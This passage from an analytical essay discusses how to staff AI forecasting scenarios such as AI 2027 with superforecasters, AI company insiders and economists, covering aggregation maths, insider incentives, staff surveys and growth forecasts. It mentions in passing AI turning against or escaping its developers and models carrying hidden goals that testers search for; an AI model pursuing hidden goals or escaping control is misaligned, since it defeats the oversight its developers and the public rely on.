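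Subject knowledge did not protect people from this error, because an expert in one field can be confidently wrong about a claim that also depends on another. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, and one expert wrote that current AI could not do such creative work at all. The leading mathematician Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Those with high forecasts often relied on a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Mayland also took the remark seriously, after considering whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Mathematicians knew how hard the problems were, but the forecast also depended on how fast AI was improving, which people inside the companies knew more about.

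### Social scientists and social change

The tournament and the panel mostly test forecasts about technology, but the weakest claims in *AI 2027* are about politics and society. The largest test of experts on social change was published in 2023. Igor Grossmann and the Forecasting Collaborative, a large international group of researchers, asked teams of social scientists to predict American trends in life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the parties, racial and gender bias, and the mood of social media. The teams received past data and forecast each month of the following year. The first round had 86 teams, and a second round six months later had 120 teams and newer data.

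On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that a quantity would stay near its historical average. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The comparison with the public is a little unfair, because combining hundreds of guesses cancels many individual mistakes, while each team of scientists was judged separately. The forecasts also covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which few models of society had allowed for. Still, an author should not expect a sociologist to predict public opinion accurately a year ahead.

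Scientists were more accurate if they had studied the particular subject, worked in teams from several disciplines, used simple models and started from past data. So for a claim about how Americans will react to mass unemployment, someone who has measured reactions to earlier layoffs is a better choice than a distinguished social theorist.

### When a newcomer improves the average

Why does combining forecasts help, and when does it fail? An exact formula gives the answer:

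squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. If t is the truth, m is the mean of the forecasts, and x is one person's forecast, then that person's error, x − t, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t). Squaring it gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². When we average this over everybody, the middle term disappears, because the differences from a mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the mean, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the formula.

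Choosing people only because they disagree does not always make a team more accurate, even though a larger variance is subtracted. Suppose the true answer is 50 and three people forecast 20, 30 and 40. The table shows what happens when somebody else replaces the person who forecast 30.

| Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
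| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 466.7 | 66.7 | 400 |
| 20, 90, 40 | 50 | 866.7 | 866.7 | 0 |
| 20, 0, 40 | 20 | 1,166.7 | 266.7 | 900 |

Adding either newcomer raised the variance of the guesses. The original three all guessed too low, so the team needed somebody who would err on the high side. The newcomer who said 90 made the average perfect, while the one who said 0 added to the shared error and more than doubled the average's squared error.

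The newcomer can improve the average without being a good forecaster. If a fourth person joins the original three and says 45, the average rises to 33.75. If the fourth person says 100 instead, the average rises to 47.5, which is much closer to the truth, even though 100 is further off than anyone else's forecast. The most accurate individual may therefore not be the person who would most improve the group's forecast.

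Averaging two groups' forecasts cannot beat the better group when both err on the same side, as happened on some questions in the 2022 tournament. Both superforecasters and experts guessed too low on the price of hydrogen, and the average of their medians is $4.00, which is worse than the superforecasters' $4.50. On the four AI results, averaging the groups' probabilities gives about 17%, worse than the experts' 24.6%. Murphy and colleagues say more generally that the wisdom of crowds, as people usually describe it, depends on independent, unbiased judgments.

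A team doesn't know the truth in advance, so it has to guess which errors its members share. Two clues are a common background and past forecasts that mostly missed in the same direction. In *AI 2027*, one company stays far ahead. The whole team accepted this, and another colleague who followed the same news probably would have too. Someone who had watched rivals catch up in the chip or aircraft industry might not have accepted it.

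The formula applies to dates, prices and probabilities, but it can't average a story in which China signs a treaty with one in which it blockades Taiwan. When the newcomer disagrees about what happens, the disagreement has to change an event in the story or become a separate branch.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Tournament forecasters answer questions that the organisers write, but a scenario author also has to think of the questions. Accuracy scores don't measure this skill, so someone with an ordinary Brier score could be the best person in a group at thinking of questions. For example, a tabletop exercise for *AI 2027* produced the idea of an AI-designed lie detector. No accuracy score would have recorded that idea, because nobody had asked for the probability of such a device.

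Scores also don't measure a forecaster's reasons. Suppose two people each give a 10% chance to a treaty between the United States and China by 2029. One believes that Beijing would never admit foreign inspectors, and the other that the Senate would never ratify. They will receive the same score whatever happens. But if the president in the scenario can make a deal without the Senate, the second person should think a treaty much more likely, and the first should hardly change his mind. The scenario writer needs to know which obstacle is real, and can't learn that from the 10%.

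After its first few steps, a scenario consists mostly of claims about what would follow if something else had already happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions first among the open problems for AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions. Skill at conditional questions is hard to measure in people too. If the condition is never met, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Even if it is met, we see only one outcome, so it remains unclear whether the first event caused the second.

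Tournament questions also need precise wording and a definite answer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real situations are messier, and adds that superforecasters are a tiny share of a group who volunteered because they enjoy forecasting. Their record is good evidence that they can give sensible estimates on clear questions, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how a government would behave in an unprecedented crisis.

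For the claim about Congress, a team could therefore start by asking the political scientist how Congress might slow an AI company if it wanted to. She might say that a separate AI law would take too long, but that a few senators could attach conditions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Her answer would give the author an event, a cause and a month. The team can then ask several superforecasters how likely such conditions are to survive the final vote, and ask the political scientist to respond if their estimate is far from hers.

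## Recruiting AI company staff and people who expect AI to go well

Kokotajlo's answer to Sun was "mostly people at AI companies". He told jasmi.news that many of them expect something roughly like *AI 2027* but are "too busy making it happen to write about it". Above all, he wanted to hear from people much more optimistic than he is. He asked them to explain how everything will turn out fine, in as much detail as possible and at least a tenth as much as *AI 2027*.

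Kokotajlo's estimates of the work behind *AI 2027* imply that a tenth of it would take one person three to six months full-time. An employee could save time by accepting the scenario up to the first point they disagree with and writing only what comes after, but that is still a lot to ask of someone with a demanding job.

Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written *What 2026 looks like* as accurately as he did, but they were busy at OpenAI, Anthropic, safety nonprofits or universities. If they wrote scenarios, the rest of the world would learn sooner what they expect. Readers could also check later which of them had understood where AI was going. He suspects people avoid writing scenarios partly because nobody can criticise a prediction they keep private.

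Kokotajlo's answer only partly fits the question, which was about gaps in his team's knowledge. He had worked at OpenAI himself, and his team's weakest claims were about Congress and Beijing, which AI engineers seldom know much about. But company staff could check how much AI speeds up research, whether a company could hide its best model for months, and how its managers would behave in a crisis. Optimists could help with the ending. The *AI 2027* team mostly believed from the start that AI would turn against its developers, and a detailed story by optimists in which it doesn't would show exactly where the two groups disagree.

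### What insiders know

AI company staff see new models before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. The makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). A scenario writer who had tried only public models would have learned of this jump in capability from the announcement.

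They also see how much of the work AI is already doing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. This affects the length of takeoff, because six times as many hours will not bring six times as much progress if people have to check the results. The figures came out in October, about two months after staff could have noticed the change themselves.

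Outsiders know least about how the companies make decisions. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a co-founder telling him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely, and adding, "I speak to them regularly. They trust me." This would help a scenario writer, because private contacts could keep the White House informed even when Congress is not. But the co-founder was trying to recruit Vendrov, and Vendrov wrote the conversation down from memory more than three years later.

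Vendrov had a junior job and says he has very little idea what was happening across the company. Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A person who trains models may know nothing about how the board would react to a government order, and a lobbyist may never have used an unreleased model. So it is better to choose people for what they have seen than for where they work.

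### What stops or distorts insider accounts

Confidentiality affects both whether insiders write and what they write about. Vendrov says his memoir leans towards emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them does not go against the spirit of the agreements he signed. Readers therefore get conversations and impressions, but a scenario writer would learn more from test results and plans. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety.

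Many insiders also have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though Nolan reports that this later fell closer to $1 trillion. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the listing made hundreds of people millionaires. Employees who own shares have a reason to write a story in which AI quickly becomes valuable and their company handles it well.

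A financial stake does not always stop people from talking about danger. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. Such a pledge reduces the personal gain, but the donor's favourite causes still get more money when the share price rises. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money.

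Employees may also repeat their employer's view without noticing. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article which says that Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". People who regularly hear the same account of the future are likely to share its mistakes, so a team with time for ten interviews should spread them over several companies.

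Former employees have fewer reasons to please the company, though some still own shares. But those who speak in public often left because they were alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A team will probably hear too much confidence from current staff and too little from people who resigned in protest, so it would help to include someone who left for an unrelated reason, such as to have a child or change careers.

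### Essays and scenarios from inside the companies

Kokotajlo wants optimists to explain how companies will align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals people intend. He also wants them to explain who will choose those goals, how they will decide, and how the decision can be democratic and fair.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published a hopeful essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, on the day of Sun's interview, and Kokotajlo was already disappointed by it. Altman was writing for a general audience, and the title of the newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his purpose well. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, complaining that many of Altman's statements sound like "pitches" and that the essay treats AI as "all upside". That isn't quite fair, because Altman expects whole classes of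 jobs to disappear and says that the safety problems still need solving.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, government and human meaning. Kokotajlo objects that the essay assumes AI will be aligned. Amodei made that assumption on purpose, and has since explained that he wanted to imagine a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. He wrote about the dangers in a separate essay in January 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends that second essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

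Anthropic's *2028* comes closer to a scenario. It describes two possible states of US-China competition in that year and openly argues for tighter chip export controls. The table compares the three texts.

| Text | Dates | How to align AI | Who chooses its goals, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Agents in 2025, new insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027 | The first step, with no method given | "Society", after a conversation that should start soon |
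| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI perhaps in 2026, then a century of progress in 5–10 years | Assumed | Hopes that AI will strengthen democracy, but no procedure |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Two pictures of 2028 | Safety work is easier if America is far ahead | Elected governments set the rules; no procedure |

Altman's dated claims have done well so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called them "a bold prediction", but coding agents did arrive in 2025, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude helped to find in November 2026 surely counts as a new insight. However, the good ending depends on someone solving the alignment problem first, and Altman doesn't say when or how this will happen.

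Kokotajlo said that *Machines of Loving Grace* had no dates, which is nearly right. Amodei did write that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, as EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) noted. He expected a century of progress in the five to ten years after that, so it would be complete between 2031 and 2036 at the earliest. Readers can eventually check that forecast, but the essay gives them no earlier events to check.

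Anthropic's paper is the clearest about what causes its two futures to differ. If the US government stops chip smuggling and the copying of American models, the best American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and otherwise China is only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a large lead would give companies time for precautions and give America the leverage to bring China into talks on AI safety. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the president turns down a treaty because America is winning. A historian of arms control could tell both teams how leading powers have usually behaved. Neither of Anthropic's futures includes AI that escapes its developers' control, so the paper does little to answer Kokotajlo's first question.

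ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written by a former evangelical Christian, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and criticizes their "unquestioned beliefs" and appeals to exclusive access to wisdom. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrain. Neither point proves Anthropic wrong, and outsiders can check much of its evidence. For example, it cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, based on the two companies' product plans. Anthropic's claim that better enforcement could secure a lead of one to two years is much harder to check, and readers should give it less weight because the company would benefit.

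Anthropic has also published an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Its outcomes range from slightly faster growth to a boom in which nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). The model is useful for the economics of a scenario, but users must supply the political events themselves.

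In 2025, Kokotajlo called the slowdown branch of *AI 2027* the most detailed positive vision of the AI future, which he found ironic. In that branch, a small group of company and government officials controls superintelligence. An optimist at an AI company who dislikes that outcome could start by explaining who else should have a say and how they would get it before the company finishes building the AI.

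### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic asked its employees and the American public many of the same questions in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among those who answered, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

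Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes a public sample of 10,980 adults from an online panel, weighted to match the population, and an unweighted staff sample of 1,334 people from all departments. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so most probably did not answer, and those who enjoy predicting AI progress may have been more eager to take part.

Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 39% figure rose to 44% when the polling company repeated the survey in September.

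Staff may expect more from AI because they know more about it. They use the newest AI every day, and 59% of them say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, to about the same degree. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of how the job market works. When the team put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied American growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

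However, the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If secret models explained the gap, staff should also have rated today's AI more highly, unless they were thinking only of models the public can use. Selection is another likely cause, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs at companies building it. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and had strong views about AI before they arrived. But the monthly expert panel's members from the AI industry made much the same forecasts as its members from other professions, which suggests that following AI closely matters more than working for an AI company.

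Knowledge and selection probably both contribute, and a single survey cannot separate their effects. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If 91% already expected a Nobel-level discovery when they started, the cause would be selection. A rise during the year would suggest that experience, or the chief executive's talks, had changed their views.

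Expecting AI to make great discoveries is also different from expecting it to go well. Kokotajlo could have answered yes with the 91%, because he expects very capable AI, but he fears the result. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin that Pew's surveys show a "night and day" gap between the worried public and optimistic AI insiders. But a team looking for optimists still has to ask each candidate how likely a good outcome is and what would bring it about.

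### Terms that make insider writing usable

Anonymity lets people write without risking their jobs, but it makes them harder to hold to account, and accountability was one of Kokotajlo's reasons for wanting them to write. Keeping the same pseudonym partly solves this, because readers can still compare a writer's old predictions with events. The core team should know who each writer is and publish what kind of work the writer does. It should also tell contributors to leave out confidential information. An insider can say that a step in a draft looks too slow without revealing which unreleased model prompted the comment, though at a small company even that comment may reveal too much. Workshops that forbid participants to reveal who said what offer protection similar to anonymity.

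Each contributor should declare their employer, any shares they own, and whether the company saw the text before publication, so that readers can judge how freely they are writing. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, for example, Carlsmith (2025) briefly tells readers that he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations but is speaking only for himself.

An outside co-author can make a scenario more credible, since Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that when Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. The co-author should have no financial tie to the company. Two professors helped write Anthropic's report on expectations, but one, Anton Korinek, also sits on the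 company's economic advisory council. A co-author can also save the insider time by interviewing them for a few hours, writing the draft and returning it for corrections. Somebody who knows Congress or China would be especially useful, since the insider probably doesn't.

The text should also put dates on the claims the good ending depends on. Critics cannot check a claim like "We solve alignment." An optimist could instead write that in March 2028, outside testers with full access to a company's best model spend three months looking for hidden goals and find none, after finding some in each of the previous two models. In the next entry, Congress might give an elected body the power to approve the goals of any more capable system, and the writer could name the companies that lobbied against this and explain why they lost.

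## Recruiting economists

AI company staff can judge how soon AI will be able to do a job, but economists are better qualified to judge whether employers will use it, what will happen to wages and tax revenue, and how fast the economy will grow. *AI 2040*, unlike *AI 2027*, has a research supplement on the economy, but it describes much faster growth than most economists expect.

Leading economists disagree widely about how much AI will affect economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares two of them. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who reviewed *AI 2027*, has scenarios in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. Hiring either of them would decide much of a team's scenario, so the team should first find out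 what economists in general expect and why they differ.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

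The organisers invited economists who had written about AI, others who had written about growth and technology, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. About 3% of all the experts they contacted finished the survey, and two of the 69 economists who did came from the famous group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the paper of the same title, describes the 69 as "leading economists". That is generous, since only 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. They were younger and more often European than the economists invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

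Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave each a probability.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days; drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47.4% |
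| Rapid | Outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers; finish years of research in months or days; assist in any home or factory | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do but did not specify how many people would use it.

The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5%, slower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. In that scenario, the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households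 would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable machines. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and political instability could offset part of the gain. Several economists also doubted that a rich country could keep growing at 10% a year or more, because none ever has. Some thought that very capable AI could reduce growth by causing unrest or leading huge numbers of people to stop working.

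The economists were unsure of their forecasts. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7% a year. People from the AI industry and AI policy gave a median forecast of 5.3%, higher than the economists' 3.5% but within that range.

Some economists seem not to have thought the rapid scenario through. Their predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress, even though AI in that scenario outperforms every clerical worker. However, each person saw only ten groups of occupations, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have pulled the forecasts towards past trends.

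The monthly expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected growth of 3.0% by 2030 if it happened, compared with 3.3% in the main survey. Economists can evidently come to think rapid AI progress is more likely without expecting more growth from it.

### How much depends on AI progress

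In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts and concluded that people disagree about AI rather than about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this conclusion on their own data by decomposing the variance of the forecasts.

Imagine picking an economist at random, letting that economist's probabilities decide whether AI progress is rapid, and then drawing a growth rate from the range the economist considers likely in that case. Repeating this many times gives a spread of growth rates. If Y is the growth rate, R is whether progress is rapid, I is the economist, E is an average and V is a variance, the total splits exactly into four parts:

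V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The table takes the parts in the same order. Its last column comes from an invented example in the paper.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, given AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy, given AI progress | 16.1% | 39.7% | 3.1% |
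| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% | 78% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 11% |

AI progress accounts for about 5% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Nearly all of that is each economist's own uncertainty about AI, and disagreement between economists about AI makes up only 0.3%. Their disagreement over what AI would do to the economy is about fifty times as large.

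In these economists' view, a scenario team that knew whether AI progress would be rapid would still face 95% of the uncertainty about growth. A team that is expert only in AI progress therefore misses most of what drives the economic outcome. Economists can explain what the remaining uncertainty consists of, so that the team can decide which parts deserve their own branch of the scenario. Recruiting them will not remove all of that uncertainty, because most of it is uncertainty that the economists themselves admit to.

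The result depends heavily on how much extra growth economists expect from rapid AI progress. The last term of the formula is the variance of their probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of that extra growth. The published figures imply that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, and that economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. With so small an effect on growth, the term would be small even if economists disagreed quite strongly about how likely rapid progress is.

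In the invented example, one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect about 2% growth otherwise. AI progress now accounts for 89% of the variance. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy but wrong about the economists in this survey.

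The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about economics. And two people who assume rapid progress may imagine AI with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the scenario's description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

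Economists disagree much more about work in the long run. Differences over the effects of AI account for about 40% of the variance in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. A scenario about jobs therefore needs at least two labour economists, preferably with different expectations.

### From 1.4-fold to 200-fold growth

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* quoted a footnote in which world GDP grows by "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, and asked whether this was a typo. It almost certainly was, because in the same footnote the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold.

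To grow 200-fold in ten years, an economy must grow about 70% a year (1.70¹⁰ ≈ 200). At the economists' 3.5%, it would grow only 1.41-fold in a decade and take about 154 years to grow 200-fold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, reports that American growth in the scenario reaches a little over 80% a year in 2033 and stays there until 2039, even though a treaty limits robots and computing power to fourfold growth a year. The reviewer thinks growth of 30–60% a year is more likely.

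Assumptions about AI's capabilities cannot explain most of the difference, because *AI 2040* keeps AI at roughly the level of the best human experts from about 2035, which is close to the survey's rapid scenario. The table shows where the two sides disagree.

| Question | *AI 2040* | Economists in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who does physical work? | Robots do almost all of it and build more robots | Building robot factories takes years |
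| Does work that needs people hold growth back? | Very little | Yes, in many industries |
| How fast do firms adopt AI? | Fast, across the economy | Over decades, as with electricity |
| What limits energy and chips? | Mainly the treaty | Supply and construction times |
| What does politics do? | America makes good choices | Trade wars and unrest slow growth |

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey traces the gap between the two groups largely to "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the company still has to test it on patients. Coey discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

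*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows how much weak links can limit output. It assumes that doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does every task it can in unlimited amounts and for free, all workers move to the remaining tasks, and people get no better at those. If h is the share of tasks that still need people, output rises to 1/h² times its old level.

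If half of all tasks still need people, output can rise only fourfold, however good AI is at the other half. If a tenth still need people, it can rise 100-fold. For a 200-fold rise, AI and robots must do about 93% of all tasks. If they do everything, this formula sets no ceiling. So an author whose scenario includes 70% growth has to explain who looks after children, repairs pipes and inspects factories. A team should ask an economist which tasks will still need people in each year of the scenario.

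History supports the economists. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers, so anyone who predicts a break from this trend needs to explain why AI is different.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that AI could make economic growth accelerate again. World growth sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Machines that can do any job would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. Economists who extrapolate from the last 150 years are relying on a period without such machines.

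This argument depends on robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so physical work would soon be automated too. Government economists accept part of this reasoning. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that AI able to perform all human tasks would cause "absolutely explosive growth", but leaves such AI out of its analysis. A scenario team that copies growth rates from an official forecast may therefore be using numbers that exclude the kind of AI in its scenario.

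The economists' forecast for 2030 is easy to defend, since nobody can rebuild an economy in a few months. Their forecast of 3.5% growth for the late 2040s is harder to defend. By then, robots able to work in any factory as cheaply as a person would have existed for nearly twenty years, long enough to build many power stations. Law, politics or a preference for human service could still keep growth low, but an economist who relies on any of these should state that assumption.

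*AI 2040* has the opposite weakness. Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, objects that the scenario's economic model moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how firms work. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replies that it has explained its reasoning at length and that Krier does not engage with it. Someone who has studied how factories adopted earlier robots could estimate how long each of those steps takes.

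Few forecasters predict growth between what economists expect and what AI people expect. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, researchers who had forecast growth of 10% a year by 2035 joked that economists would call them insane for going so high and AI people for going so low. RAND used a growth model to look ahead to 2045 and estimated that embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

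### How fast AI spreads

Much of the argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. But they expect those abilities to improve quickly and consider AI transformative.

In 2024, people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours. The median economist in the survey expected 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progress is rapid. On the rapid-progress forecast, people would still do three-quarters of their work without AI, even though it would outperform every paralegal. One of the Epoch AI researchers saw the evidence differently, saying that diffusion has been extraordinarily fast so far and that the expected roadblocks have mostly not appeared.

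Slow diffusion would delay some parts of a scenario more than others. A hospital needs approval from regulators, insurers and its own staff before it can replace a doctor with AI, while an AI company can use its newest model for research without anyone else's permission. In *AI 2027*, takeoff happens mostly inside one company, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay it much. Slow adoption would, however, delay the revenue that pays for the company's data centres, which strengthens Anton Leicht's objection about its funding.

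### Two ways of joining the fields

The obvious way to divide the work is for AI specialists to write down what AI can do each year and for economists to work out what follows. The survey did this, and the approach is easy to copy. But the economy also affects AI, because companies need money to buy chips.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, uses equations to describe how the economy affects AI and how AI affects the economy. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The added computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips. The model also makes it costly to expand factories or computing power very quickly.

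Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds several obstacles that the first version of its model left out: uncertain investors, workers who cannot change jobs easily, and benefits from AI development that go to people other than the investor. In the model, world output still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak. Growth became explosive as AI approached full automation.

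In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called some of the model's cost assumptions controversial. He also suggested studying how real investment would differ from the choices of the model's ideal planner. But he considered written-down equations a valuable starting point. In a scenario team, an AI specialist could change the assumption about how much computing power automation needs, an economist could change the assumptions about obstacles, and both could see which change affected the result more.

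In the model behind Anthropic's interactive scenarios, Korinek and colleagues ask users how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it helps with each task, how often it replaces workers rather than assisting them, and how much new work appears. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, enough to quadruple the economy in a decade if it lasted. Chad Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one that suggests 4% more output by 2040, so the choice of assumptions can matter more than the choice of economist.

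Besides politics, Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophes, recessions, financial crises and fast progress in robotics. A scenario team could ask other specialists to cover these.

Economists can also contribute without writing equations. Convergence Analysis organised a two-day conference, Threshold 2030, in Boston in October 2024, with about 30 economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters. The participants described the economy of 2030 under different assumptions about AI, drew diagrams of what drives economic measures such as productivity, and wrote forecasting questions about those measures. The diagrams are probably the most useful to a scenario author, because each arrow is a claim about cause and effect that someone can challenge. Two days is too short to work out how strong each effect is, so a team would have to follow up with a model or more interviews.

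### Which economists to look for

A team should recruit a growth economist first if its scenario runs past about 2030. Before hiring one, the team can ask how fast the economy would grow if machines could do every job as cheaply as people. Candidates should be able to defend their answer, for example by naming what holds growth back if they say 3% a year, or who would build the factories if they say 70%. A candidate who refuses to consider the question will be of little help with a scenario that assumes such machines exist.

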